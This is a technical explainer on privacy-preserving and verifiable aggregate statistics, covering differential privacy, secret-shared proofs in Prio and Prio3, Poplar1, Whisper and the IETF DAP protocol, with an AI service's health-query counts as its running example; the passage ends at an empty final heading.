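# Privacy-preserving verifiable statistics and the protection of user data in AI services

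## Publishing totals about users without seeing each user's data

Privacy-preserving statistics is the part of computer security that studies how to compute totals, averages and similar figures about a group of people without giving anyone the individual records. A verifiable statistic is one that someone without the data can check, for example through a proof, a signature or a hardware certificate. The field draws on cryptography, the mathematics of random noise and special processor hardware. Some of its methods have been in products for years. *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (2021) lists deployments by Google, Apple and Microsoft.

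Suppose an AI assistant has a million users, and the company behind it wants to publish how many of them asked about epilepsy this week. The company could keep every conversation, search the logs and count. That would give the right number, but it would also leave the company with a list of people who may have epilepsy, when it needed only the total. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same case, in which the operator of a health-information app wants to know which pages people use.

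In the private version, each user's device works out a single contribution, 1 if the user asked about epilepsy and 0 if not, and only the sum of the contributions becomes known. (An assistant that runs in a data centre receives the question anyway in order to answer it. There the private count protects only against the further copying, keeping and analysing of records.)

### Who might want to learn or falsify what

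The users want to keep their answers private, but some of them are dishonest. A drug maker with a few thousand accounts might want to make epilepsy look common, and someone with a modified app might just want to make the total wrong.

The service wants the total. It may also want the list, for advertising or to sell to an insurer, and it may want the published total to be wrong. For example, it might want to understate how many people take medical advice from its chatbot if a regulator is worried about the practice. One or more servers, called aggregators, sit between the users and the service and combine the users' contributions into a total. The service may run all the aggregators or leave some to other organisations, and whoever runs one can be curious, careless or bribed.

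An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a university group, should be able to check that a published total is correct without receiving each user's data, such as medical records. *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Public Verifiability Against Internal Adversaries* (Palazzo, Dekker et al., 2024) describes a method that lets anyone check the total, including the users. The method is designed for cases where the aggregator lies and some of the users help it.

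### Four claims in one phrase

"Verifiable private statistics" can refer to four different claims, and a system can deliver one of them without the others.

Input validity means that each contribution has the permitted form, here 0 or 1. A user who manages to send 40 is counted as forty people, and nobody will notice the 40 once the system hides individual contributions. A valid contribution can still be false, because a user who never mentioned epilepsy can send a 1.

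Output correctness means that the published figure is the result of the stated computation on the contributions received. The concern here is cheating by the service and its aggregators. Palazzo and colleagues call the property unforgeability and point out that the classical protocols for private sums lack it, because the aggregator can publish any number and no other party can tell. Those protocols rely on the legal and reputational consequences of cheating, which are a weak deterrent when nobody can detect it.

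An aggregator can pass that test and still mislead, for example by dropping 3,000 contributions and adding the rest correctly. Inclusion, the property that every eligible contribution was counted exactly once, rules this out. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) illustrates the danger with a vote on pizza toppings, in which a server that can guess how certain people will vote leaves them out. Palazzo and colleagues describe older designs that enforce inclusion by giving each user a piece of a signing key, so that the signature on the total is valid only if everybody took part. With these designs, one phone with a flat battery can hold up the whole count.

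Finally, the published figure should reveal little about any one person. Even a valid, correct and complete total can expose someone's data. Barnes and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a batch has only one contribution and the sum is therefore that contribution. Subtraction can expose a person's data in larger batches. If the service publishes a total before and after one person closes an account, the difference may be that person's answer. An attacker can also use subtraction in a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many fake users. If the attacker supplies all but one of the contributions, they can subtract their own from the total to get the remaining one.

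The word "verifiable" has different meanings in different literatures. In the Internet-Draft by Barnes and colleagues, a working document in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) series, it refers to input validity, meaning that the aggregators can detect and discard contributions that lack the permitted form. According to the draft, an aggregator can still change the total, undetected, by altering its own part of the result.

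Biswas and Cormode use "verifiable" to mean that the published output is correct, including the random noise that many systems add to a total to protect individuals. A service that publishes too low a figure can blame the noise. It cannot reveal the noise to prove its honesty, because anyone could then subtract it and recover the exact total. Biswas and Cormode therefore require the publisher to prove that it drew the noise honestly. In one of their two settings, however, a single server reads every contribution in plaintext. A system that is verifiable in the IETF draft's sense may therefore give an auditor no protection against a lying aggregator, and one that is verifiable in Biswas and Cormode's sense may hide nothing from the server.

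### The building blocks

A secret share is one of several random-looking pieces of a value that reveal it only when all are combined. Suppose a device wants to share a 1 between two servers, using arithmetic that wraps round at 101, as a clock wraps round at 12. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 57, and sends it to the first server. It sends 45 to the second, because 57 + 45 = 102, which wraps to 1. Either number alone is random and reveals nothing about the value. Each server sums the shares it holds from all users, and adding the two sums gives the total (a real system wraps at a number far above any possible total). Privacy depends on non-collusion, the assumption that the servers' operators do not pool the shares they hold. Input validity needs a separate check, because a device could send 57 and 84, which combine to 40 instead of 1, and neither server could detect this from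 its own share.

A commitment is a cryptographic sealed value. The sender computes a string Com(x, r) from the value x and a random number r, and publishes it. The string hides x, and the sender cannot later open it as anything else; cryptographers call these properties hiding and binding. Biswas and Cormode use commitments that can be combined while sealed:

Com(x₁, r₁) ⊗ Com(x₂, r₂) = Com(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂)

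With these an auditor can take a million sealed contributions and build a sealed version of their total, without opening a single one.

People usually check a computation by repeating it, but *Distributed Security* (2026) observes that a verifier who lacks the data cannot do this. A zero-knowledge proof shows the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true, such as "this commitment contains either 0 or 1", without revealing anything else about the data. An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a prover whose statement is false fails except with negligible probability. The proof is zero-knowledge if a simulator that never had the hidden data could have produced everything the verifier sees, because the verifier then cannot have learned the hidden data from it.

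The remaining building blocks are hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory even with full control of the operating system. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the software running inside, which a user's device can check before it sends anything. Because the fingerprint helps only someone who knows which program it belongs to, some services enter their software in a transparency log, a public record that they can add to but not rewrite. The TEE's isolation is not guaranteed. Gascón and Raykova (2026), who describe a Google system that uses TEEs in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding side channels, indirect leaks through which an attacker can learn what happens inside.

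### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy makes the fourth claim, limited disclosure, exact. Let M be the procedure that turns the contributions into a published figure. Let X and X′ be two data sets that differ in one person's contribution, and let T be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such X, X′ and T,

Pr[M(X) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ T] + δ

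This means that if one person, Anna, had answered differently, the service would have been almost as likely to publish the same result. Epsilon (ε) sets how much the two probabilities may differ, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, normally far below one over the number of users. M must include some randomness, because an exact count always changes when Anna's answer does.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is e, about 2.72. Suppose an insurer already knows the answers of the other 999,999 users and estimates a 1% chance that Anna asked about epilepsy. After seeing the published figure, the insurer can justify raising that estimate to at most 2.7%. If the initial estimate is 50%, the limit is 73%. This increase is not small, which matters when a company describes ε = 1 as strong protection.

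The protection a given epsilon provides also depends on the privacy unit and the privacy budget. The privacy unit is whatever the guarantee protects as one item, which in the example is one user for one week. The privacy budget is the total privacy loss permitted over all results drawn from the same data. In the simplest accounting, epsilons add, so 52 weekly counts at ε = 1 protect a year of Anna's behaviour only at ε = 52, which is close to no guarantee. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but every release still adds to the privacy loss.

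The US standards agency NIST depicts differential privacy as a pyramid with epsilon at the top and data collection at the bottom, where each layer depends on those beneath it. The formula covers only what the service publishes, not the raw answers a server has already collected.

### Noise on the total and noise on every device

Who adds the noise greatly affects accuracy. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes central, local and distributed models by whom the user trusts with raw data.

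In the central model, a trusted server adds up the true contributions and then adds noise once. One person can change a count by at most 1, so noise from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, regardless of the number of users. If 12,000 people asked about epilepsy, the figure published at ε = 1 would fall within 3 of that about 95% of the time. Noise this small is also a poor excuse for a wrong total if someone has an independent figure to compare, because it can explain a discrepancy of 3 but hardly one of 500.

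In the local model the users trust nobody, and each device randomises its own answer before sending it. The standard method for a yes/no question is randomised response. The device sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. If 12,000 of a million users really asked, the expected number of "yes" reports is about 274,500, compared with about 268,900 if nobody had asked. The server divides the difference by 0.46 (the 73% minus the 27%) to recover 12,000.

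The trouble is that the whole signal is some 5,500 extra yeses on top of 269,000 random ones, and the random ones fluctuate. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2017) gives the variance of the estimate for n users and d possible answers:

n · (d − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)²

For a million users, two answers and ε = 1 this is about 920,700, so the standard deviation is about 960.

| People who asked | Typical error, noise on the total | Typical error, noise on every device |
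|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.4 (0.5%) | 960 (320%) |
| 12,000 | 1.4 (0.01%) | 960 (8%) |
| 300,000 | 1.4 (0.0005%) | 960 (0.3%) |

Randomised response works for something a third of users do, but it is useless for a rare disease, and people most want protection for rare, sensitive things. The error is larger if each device reports which of 1,000 conditions its user asked about. With this simple encoding, the same formula gives an error of about 18,400 for every condition.

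*Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that any local method for summing bits has an error of at least the order of √n/ε, compared with 1/ε for the central model, so better randomisation cannot close the gap between the two. The paper notes that only companies with billions of users, such as Apple and Google, had so far deployed the local model.

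Local noise also increases how much a dishonest device can distort the total. In the estimator from *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021), each "yes" adds 1.58 to the estimate at ε = 1 and each "no" subtracts 0.58, to correct for the expected false answers. A device that skips the randomisation and always sends "yes" therefore counts as 1.58 people. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) counters this by having the device and the server each supply part of the randomness. The device must then prove in zero knowledge that it applied this randomness to a value it had committed to.

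Cheu and colleagues studied an intermediate design in which devices add a little noise and send their answers through a shuffler, a relay that mixes the messages so that the recipient cannot tell who sent which. Because an observer sees only the anonymous messages, the noise has to protect the total rather than each message. For a yes/no count, the error falls to the order of √log(1/δ)/ε and no longer grows with the number of users, but users must now trust the shuffler.

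### Replacing the trusted collector

Because of the gap between 1.4 and 960, designers want a protected central sum, which gives one total with noise added only once and no central party that can read the contributions. Such designs are usually called "trust-minimised". Gascón and Raykova use "zero-trust", meaning that the design reduces the trust needed in any single entity. These designs still require some parties to be honest, but fewer of them, and they state which parties must be honest and for what.

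Privacy and correctness can depend on different assumptions about who is honest. In the scheme of Barnes and colleagues, contributions stay private as long as one aggregator is honest, but the total is correct only if all of them are honest. The scheme of Palazzo and colleagues tolerates an aggregator that colludes with all but two of the users, but it needs a trusted dealer who hands out the keys at the start and takes no further part.

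Three main methods can replace the trusted collector. In the first, used by the Prio system, each device splits its data into secret shares and sends them to aggregators run by separate operators. No operator ever holds a whole contribution, but the method depends on the operators not colluding. In the second, secure aggregation, a single server receives encrypted or masked contributions and learns their sum but no individual contribution. This depends on keeping the keys out of the server's reach. In the third, devices send their contributions to an attested TEE, which releases only the noisy total. This depends on trusting the chip and its manufacturer. The methods can also be combined, as in the Google system that Gascón and Raykova describe, which runs secure aggregation inside a TEE so that someone who breaks into the hardware still finds only encrypted contributions.

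## Splitting contributions between servers and checking them with proofs

With secret shares, two servers can add up numbers that neither can read. For example, if the first and third of three users asked about epilepsy, their devices hold 1, 0 and 1. Using arithmetic that wraps round at 101, each device splits its value into two shares and sends one to server A and the other to server B.

| | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
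|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| User 2 | 0 | 90 | 11 |
| User 3 | 1 | 58 | 44 |
| Sum, wrapped at 101 | 2 | 84 | 19 |

Server A's shares add up to 185, which wraps to 84, and server B's add up to 120, which wraps to 19. The servers publish 84 and 19. Anyone can add these to get 103, which wraps to 2.

The operator of server A learns nothing about user 1's value from the 37, because the device drew it at random from 101 possibilities and was equally likely to draw it for either value. Server B holds 64 if the value is 0 and 65 if it is 1, but A's operator can't see B's share. Server B's operator also learns nothing from its share alone. A 65 can come from a value of 1 and a draw of 37, or from a value of 0 and a draw of 36, and the two draws were equally likely. More computing power does not help either operator, because a single share contains no information about the value.

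The device has to draw a new random number each time. If it sent server A 37 again next week, and B's share went from 65 to 64, an operator of server B who knew about the reuse could tell that the user had stopped asking about epilepsy.

### A user who sends 40

A fourth user joins with a modified app that sends 12 to server A and 28 to server B, which are shares of 40. The servers publish 96 and 47, which combine to 42, and neither server has received anything unusual. The user could also send 50 and 50, which combine to 100. Sums wrap to zero at 101, so 100 acts as −1 and cancels another user's 1.

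Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) point out that an app developer could inflate the count of people using the app to get it onto the app store's home page. Their system, Prio, lets the servers reject an invalid value, such as a 40 where each user should send 0 or 1, without learning what any honest user sent.

Prio starts from an equation that only permitted values satisfy. For a yes/no count it is x(x − 1) = 0. The values 0 and 1 pass, while 40 gives 40 × 39 = 1,560, which wraps to 45. (The wrapping number has to be prime. If it were 100, a contribution of 25 would pass, because 25 × 24 = 600 wraps to 0.)

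The servers cannot evaluate this equation using only their own shares, because it requires multiplying hidden values. Each server can add shares, or multiply them by a known constant, without communicating with the other, and the results are shares of the right answer. But if server A holds a and server B holds b, where x = a + b, then x² = a² + 2ab + b², and neither server can compute 2ab alone.

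### Prio's proof, step by step

The device holds x, so it can do the multiplication itself and leave the servers to check the result. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call their method a secret-shared non-interactive proof.

The designers first write the rule for a permitted contribution as a validity circuit, a fixed and public sequence of additions and multiplications. The rule x(x − 1) = 0 needs one multiplication, called a gate, with inputs x and x − 1. More complicated rules need more gates, numbered from 1 to M.

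The device then constructs two polynomials, f and g. At t = 1, f has the gate's first input as its value and g has the second, so f(1) = x and g(1) = x − 1. With more gates, f and g also pass through the inputs of gate 2 at t = 2, and so on. At t = 0 the device gives each polynomial a random value, which will hide the rest. Suppose user 1, with x = 1, draws 5 and 7. With only one gate, f and g are straight lines:

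f(t) = 5 − 4t  
g(t) = 7 − 7t  
h(t) = f(t) · g(t) = 35 − 63t + 28t²

The gate's output is the value of the third polynomial, h, at 1, where h(1) = f(1) · g(1) = x(x − 1), which is 0 here. The device sends each server a share of f(0), of g(0) and of every coefficient of h.

Each server can now compute its own share of h(1), and together they can check that h(1) is 0. A cheating device could send any polynomial that is 0 at t = 1, so the servers also have to check that h is f times g. They do this at a single random point r, which they choose only after the device has sent everything.

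Suppose r = 10. On this line f(10) = 10x − 9f(0), so each server can compute its share of f(10) by multiplying its shares of x and f(0) by these constants and subtracting. Server A holds 37 as its share of x and, say, 70 as its share of f(0), which gives 370 − 630 = −260, or 43 after wrapping. Server B holds 65 and 36, which gives 23 after wrapping. These results are shares of f(10) = 66. The servers get shares of g(10) = 38 and h(10) = 84 in the same way. The proof passes because 66 × 38 = 2,508, which wraps to 84.

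With x = 40 and the same random draws, the true product is 35 + t + 9t² after wrapping, which equals 45 at t = 1. The cheating device needs a polynomial that equals 0 there, so it has to send a different one, such as 35 + t + 65t². At r = 10, the servers find that f times g is 36 but the polynomial they received gives 81, so they discard the contribution.

A cheat can get lucky. Two different quadratics can agree at up to two points, and the device may have picked a fake that happens to agree at r. Prio also multiplies the whole difference by r, which adds a third bad point at zero. The general bound on a cheat's chance of success, called the soundness error, is

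(2M + 1) / |F|

where |F| is the number of values before the arithmetic wraps round. In the example this is 3/101, about 3%, which is far too high. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh mostly used arithmetic with 87-bit numbers in their experiments, where even a circuit with 1,000 gates has an error of about 1 in 10²³.

The servers still have to multiply f(10) by g(10), and both values are hidden. Prio does this with a technique Donald Beaver published in 1991. Servers can safely multiply two shared values if they already hold shares of three random numbers a, b and c with ab = c. Producing these triples normally takes a lot of work, but in Prio the device supplies them. A device that supplies a false triple shifts the test result by a fixed amount, which it must set without access to r. Because the test includes an extra factor of r, no fixed shift can cancel the error for every r.

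### Getting other statistics out of sums

Prio's servers combine data only by adding, so any other statistic must be computed from sums. Each device encodes its value as a short list of numbers, the validity circuit checks that the list is consistent, and the servers add the lists position by position.

To compute a mean, the collector divides the sum by the number of contributions. If the permitted values run from 0 to 255, the device also sends the eight binary digits of its number. The circuit checks that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the number. The servers then discard the digits.

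For a variance, the device sends x and x², and the circuit checks that the second number is the square of the first. Suppose three users asked 2, 4 and 6 health questions this week. The sums are 12 and 56, so the mean is 4 and the variance is 56/3 − 4² ≈ 2.67.

To build a histogram of which of 100 conditions users asked about, each device sends 100 numbers, with a 1 for the condition its user asked about and a 0 for each of the others. The circuit checks that every number is 0 or 1 and that they add up to 1. If the buckets have a natural order, such as age groups, the collector can also find medians and other quantiles from the histogram.

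A linear regression takes four sums. To predict blood pressure (y) from daily steps (x), which is an example from the Prio paper, each device sends x, x², y and xy. With n users, the slope of the best-fitting line is

(n·Σxy − Σx·Σy) / (n·Σx² − (Σx)²)

and the intercept follows from the same sums.

Some of these encodings reveal more than the statistic. The variance encoding also reveals the mean, and the encoding for a regression with several inputs reveals how all the inputs vary together. Other statistics would need impractically long encodings. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that for an exact median of n numbers between 1 and n, the encoding's length must grow almost in proportion to n. With a million users, every device would have to upload tens of thousands of entries.

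### The 2017 experiments

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran Prio on five eight-core Amazon servers, in Virginia, California, Oregon, Ireland and Frankfurt, with three more machines simulating the users. In a test where the servers added up lists of zeros and ones, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a single server that simply received everyone's data. A version with conventional zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on public-key cryptography, was 267 times slower. For a psychological survey with 434 true/false questions, a device took 26 milliseconds to prepare its contribution, and the servers took under 2 milliseconds on average to process it.

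Most of the 5.7-fold slowdown probably comes from running five servers instead of one, rather than from the proofs. In the same summing test, five servers with secret shares and no proofs were already slower than the single server, because they had to coordinate their work. In another test, a regression with two input variables, the single unprotected server handled 14,688 contributions a second. Five servers with secret shares and no proofs handled 2,687, and adding the proofs reduced this only to 2,608. With twelve variables, the proofs roughly halved the rate, from 2,547 to 1,312.

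The 267 figure describes one family of proofs, in the paper's own implementation, on hardware from a decade ago. It still explains why the design became popular, since checking millions of contributions with conventional proofs in 2017 would have taken a great deal of computation.

### Prio3, the current version

Prio3 is the version that Barnes and colleagues specify in their Internet-Draft. The newest version, from August 2026, leaves the protocol as it was in the June draft. A count or sum goes through four steps:

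1. **Shard.** The device encodes its value, computes the proof, and splits both into shares. One aggregator, the leader, gets its shares in full. Any other aggregator gets a 32-byte random seed, from which it can generate its own shares, so adding an aggregator costs the device very little upload.
2. **Verify.** Each aggregator runs the check on its own shares and sends the others a short message. Together the messages show whether the contribution is valid, and the aggregators discard it if it is not.
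3. **Aggregate.** Each aggregator adds its share of every accepted contribution to a running sum.
4. **Combine.** The aggregators send their sums to the collector, which is whoever wants the statistic. The collector adds them up. (The draft calls this step "unsharding".) The aggregators themselves need not learn the total.

Prio3 replaces the original proofs with "fully linear proofs", which Boneh, Boyle and colleagues introduced in 2019. The device still fits a polynomial through the multiplication gates, and the servers still check it at a random point. They no longer need Beaver's technique because they reveal f(r), g(r) and h(r) to each other, which are 66, 38 and 84 in the example, and multiply f(r) by g(r) directly. This is safe because the device chose f(0) and g(0) at random, which makes f(10) and g(10) random too, whatever x is.

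This check is safe only once per contribution, though. If the servers checked the same contribution again at r = 20, they would learn that f(20) is 26. Two points determine a straight line, so they could work out f(1), which is x. The draft therefore allows each Prio3 contribution in only one aggregation. It also requires the aggregators to fix the secret key that determines r before they process any contributions, and to keep the key from users, because a device that knew r in advance could make a fake that agrees at that point.

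The new proofs are also shorter for long contributions. In the original Prio, checking a histogram with 100 buckets takes 100 multiplication gates, and the proof contains 206 numbers. Prio3 can split the buckets into 10 chunks of 10 and treat the check on each chunk as one large gate with 20 inputs. The proof then contains 51 numbers: 20 random starting values and 31 that describe the product polynomial. The length of such a proof grows with the square root of the number of buckets.

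Prio3 merges many checks into one by multiplying each by a different power of a random number and adding the results. Without these weights, a dishonest user could choose several wrong entries whose errors cancel. The device needs the random number to write its proof, so it derives the number by hashing its own shares. A dishonest user could therefore keep generating shares offline until the hash produces a number that hides the error. The draft makes this search impractically long by using either 128-bit numbers for histograms or at least three separate proofs with 64-bit numbers. Plain counts and sums don't need the shared random number, so one proof with 64-bit numbers is enough.

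Since version 18, the draft has also used a more efficient method for range proofs, which show that a number lies between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 200, eight ordinary binary digits allow too much, because they stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 and can represent any number up to 255. The new method makes the last digit stand for 73 instead of 128. The first seven digits add up to at most 127, and 127 + 73 = 200, so the eight digits can represent every number from 0 to 200 and none above it. The previous method needed twice as many numbers.

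The formulas in the draft give the following sizes, before encryption and message headers.

| Statistic | Leader's share of the value | Leader's share of the proof | Message from each server during the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count (0 or 1) | 8 bytes | 40 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Sum of numbers from 0 to 200 | 64 bytes | 256 bytes | 24 bytes |
| Histogram, 100 buckets in chunks of 10 | 1,600 bytes | 816 bytes | 384 bytes |

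A chunk length of 7 is slightly better than 10 here, giving a proof of 720 bytes, because the proof system rounds the number of gates up to a power of two. Barnes and colleagues recommend finding the best length by trial and error.

### Prio+ and shares that are always valid

*Prio+*, which Addanki, Garbe and colleagues published in 2022, avoids the range proof by changing how devices split their values. A device splits each binary digit into two bits, which are equal if the digit is 0 and different if it is 1. Every pair of bits stands for 0 or 1, so a device cannot send 40 in a yes/no count. Before the servers can add these shares, they have to convert them with the formula x = a + b − 2ab, where a and b are the two bits. Computing the product ab requires communication between the servers for every digit. Prio+ therefore moves work from the devices to the servers, which is more useful when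 the devices are old phones than when traffic between the servers is the main constraint. The splitting method alone enforces only ranges such as 0 to 255, so rules like "at most 200" or "exactly one bucket" still need a separate check.

### Finding common strings with Poplar1

A histogram requires a list of buckets in advance, but nobody has a list of every question people might type into a chatbot or every web address that might crash a browser. Poplar1, the other scheme in the draft by Barnes and colleagues, needs no such list to find the strings that at least T users share.

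It does this by extending prefixes. Suppose ten users each hold a three-bit string, and T is 3. Four users hold 101, two hold 010, two hold 011, one holds 100 and one holds 110.

| Round | Counts the collector receives | Prefixes it extends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: 4 users, 1: 6 users | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 00: none, 01: 4 users, 10: 5 users, 11: 1 user | 01 and 10 |
| 3 | 010: 2 users, 011: 2 users, 100: 1 user, 101: 4 users | None, and 101 is the result |

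With 256-bit strings there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, but the servers only ever look at the few branches that enough users share.

The device uploads its data once, and the servers can then count any prefix. The device gives each of the two servers a short key, which expands into a tree with one node for every possible prefix. At most nodes, the two servers generate identical random numbers, and one server flips the sign of its numbers so that each pair sums to 0. The numbers differ along the path to the user's string, where corrections that the device sends to both servers make each pair sum to 1. A single server cannot tell which nodes are on the path.

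Before counting, the servers check that each user adds 1 to at most one prefix per round. This check takes two rounds of messages, compared with one in Prio3. For 256-bit strings, the upload is about 12.5 kilobytes per server.

Poplar1 reveals more than its result. In the example, the result is only that 101 is common. While finding it, the collector also learned that exactly one user has the string 100, and that four users have strings beginning with 01, although neither 010 nor 011 is common. With real text, thirty users might type thirty different questions that all begin with "can I drive with epilepsy". The collector would learn this shared beginning because it is common, even though none of the full questions is. Barnes and colleagues say that this leak is inherent in any scheme that uses trees this way.

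A dishonest collector who works with one of the two servers can do more harm. That server can alter its output to make a rare prefix look common, so that the honest server agrees to extend it. By repeating this each round, they can recover one person's whole string. Barnes and colleagues call this a steering attack. They see differential privacy as the only practical, general defence and recommend adding it to every search for common strings.

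### Whisper and the traffic between servers

In Prio3 the servers exchange a message about every contribution. The total traffic between them becomes significant, particularly because the shorter proofs have made these messages longer. The messages grow with the chunk length, whereas in the original Prio they had the same size for every statistic.

*Private Analytics via Streaming, Sketching, and Silently Verifiable Proofs*, by Rathee, Zhang and colleagues, presents Whisper, a system that removes most of this traffic. The device computes the messages the servers would exchange during the check and sends them the transcript. Each server confirms that its own messages in the transcript are correct and computes a single number, called a tag. If the contribution is valid, the two servers' tags add up to zero.

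The gain comes from checking many contributions together. The servers multiply their tags by the same random weights, add up the results across the batch, and compare one 128-bit number. If any contribution is invalid, the combined result is almost certainly not zero. The servers then split the batch into smaller groups and test each one, repeating this until they have isolated the invalid contributions.

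Rathee and colleagues tested Whisper with one server in Iowa and one in Virginia. Each of 100,000 users contributed a list of 1,024 numbers, and 1% of the users cheated. Each server sent the other 0.2 MB, compared with 415 MB under Prio3, while each user uploaded 303 KB, compared with 274 KB under Prio3. This comparison uses Prio3 set up to keep users' uploads small. Against a setup that favours the servers, the improvement is at most 30-fold.

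Whisper saves much less money than traffic. Cloud companies usually charge for outgoing data but not for incoming data, so shifting traffic from the servers to the users lowers the bill. At Google Cloud's prices, Whisper cuts the estimated cost of running the servers by a factor of about two on average and three at best. The servers need about 1.4 times as much computing time.

Whisper has its own method for finding common strings. Each device hashes its string into one of a limited number of buckets, and the servers add up the strings in each bucket bit by bit. If one string dominates a bucket, the majority value of each bit gives that string. The result is approximate, but the servers can process contributions as they arrive and do not have to store them. With 1.75 million uploads, Poplar (the research system on which Poplar1 is based) ran out of memory on a 64 GB server and took four days.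 Whisper took about two hours, with settings that give at least a 99.9% chance of finding all the common strings. Whisper's uploads are 14 to 17 times as large as Poplar's, but still under 500 kilobytes.

### What holds when a server cheats

Like the scheme of Barnes and colleagues, Whisper and the original Prio protect privacy as long as one server is honest, even if all the other servers and any number of users conspire. But the total is correct only if every server follows the protocol.

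A server can easily falsify the total. In the first example, server B has published 19, so if the operator of server A wants a total of 50, it can publish 31 instead of 84. Nobody can detect this, because an honest sum of random shares could also have been 31. An outsider receives two numbers and no evidence that either is right, so the input checks don't help an auditor who suspects the service itself. They also don't stop a user from falsely reporting a 1. Proving the total to an outsider requires further tools, such as commitments.

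A dishonest server can also interfere with the checks. By sending a wrong message during verification, it can make valid contributions look invalid and so exclude chosen users. If it shares the secret verification key with a user, that user can get an invalid value such as 40 accepted. Excluding users threatens privacy too, because it can leave a batch with only one real user. The honest server must therefore withhold its sum until it has accepted contributions from enough real users.

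Even then the total is exact, so it offers no protection against subtraction. The June version of the draft introduced secret sharing as another way to build a private measurement system, alongside noise. In the August version, Barnes and colleagues call the two methods complementary and say that a complete system typically needs both.

Adding servers protects privacy better but increases the risk that an operator can falsify the total. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. With two servers, there is a 0.25% chance that both are dishonest and can read every contribution, and a 9.75% chance that at least one can falsify the total. With five servers, the chance that all are dishonest falls to 0.00003%, while the chance that at least one can falsify the total rises to 23%.

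Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh considered guaranteeing a correct total despite faulty servers, but decided that it was probably not worth the drawbacks. If a system with s servers produces the right total even when k of them misbehave, it can protect privacy against at most s − k − 1 dishonest servers. A two-server system that tolerates one faulty server therefore can't protect privacy against even one dishonest server. If the total must be right whatever server B does, server A must be able to compute it alone. Server A could then do the same for a batch with only one user, which would reveal that user's contribution.

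## The two-server design in browsers and phones

Prio3 covers the arithmetic of a private count. A working service also needs rules for who receives which share, when the servers may release a total, and how they handle a report that arrives twice. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, sets out these rules. The protocol, known as DAP, requires exactly two servers, whereas Prio3 works with two or more. Two of the draft's five authors work at the internet company Cloudflare and two at the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the American nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free encryption certificates.

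### One report from phone to total

Suppose an AI service uses DAP to count the people who ask about epilepsy each week, and Anna is one of them. The service, called the collector, first defines a task, which sets what the phones report, how they encode it and the minimum number of reports in a total. One server, the leader, coordinates the work, and the other, the helper, assists it.

Anna's phone splits her 1 and the proof that it is valid into two shares. It encrypts one share with the leader's public key and the other with the helper's, and sends both to the leader in a single report. The leader passes on the helper's share but cannot read or change it. The report also carries a random ID and a time, which the phone rounds to hide exactly when Anna asked.

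Both servers reject a report if they have already seen its ID. Without this rule, an attacker could put 1,000 copies of Anna's report into a batch with reports from 999 other people. The total would be at least 1,000 if she had asked about epilepsy and at most 999 if she had not. Each report also carries a time. The servers can refuse reports from periods that closed long ago, so they don't have to store every ID forever.

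The servers then check the proof and add up their shares as in Prio3. When the collector asks for the week's total, the servers check that the batch has reached the minimum size, and then each encrypts its sum for the collector.

A collector can get around a minimum group size by subtracting one total from another. Educated Guesswork's *Privacy Preserving Measurement 3* gives the example of a group with only one woman, where the difference between the group's total salary and the men's total is her salary. DAP prevents this by letting each report count towards only one total. This rule is a problem for Poplar1, whose search for common strings has to count the same reports again in every round. The rule also does not stop fake users from helping to meet the minimum, which applies to reports rather than people.

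| Party | What it can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Its own shares, the report times and the phones' network addresses | The helper's shares, which it receives in encrypted form |
| Helper | Its own shares and the report times | The leader's shares |
| Collector | The two sums and the number of reports | Any single share |

A relay between the phone and the leader can hide the phone's network address. The code Mozilla uses to send DAP reports from Firefox includes this option.

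The collector may also write the task, and it could set the minimum batch size to 1. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP* (Wang and Patton, 2026) therefore proposes sending the full settings with the requests, so that the phone and both servers can refuse a task that protects users too weakly. The task's ID is a hash of its settings, so parties with different settings have different IDs and cannot process each other's reports. Wang and Patton advise treating the task's author as an attacker, who might, for example, create a task for Anna's phone alone in order to recognise her report. If her phone requires a larger minimum batch size, the attacker learns that she sent a report but not what it contained. However, this defence depends on the phone's software, which the company that wants the total often writes too.

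### Still a draft

Engineers from Cloudflare, Mozilla and ISRG began work on the protocol in February 2021, according to *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* by Divvi Up, ISRG's aggregation service. The IETF's history of the draft (2026) shows that the responsible working group began a last call, its final round of comments, in September 2025. The draft went back for revision in December, partly because it depends on the draft by Barnes and colleagues, which specifies Prio3 and had not yet reached its own last call.

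In May 2026, Geoghegan told the group that the editors hoped to restart the last call after version 18 of DAP (*draft-ietf-ppm-dap-18 update*, 2026). Version 19 followed in July, and Geoghegan and colleagues still label it "Work in Progress". Version 22 of the draft by Barnes and colleagues, the newest, dates from August. Its intended status is "informational", so only DAP is on course to become a standard.

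Companies can use a draft protocol, but its versions are often incompatible. In April 2026, Firefox still uploaded reports with a type of web request that version 10 of DAP had replaced in February 2024, so it was probably using a version more than two years old.

### Who has used it

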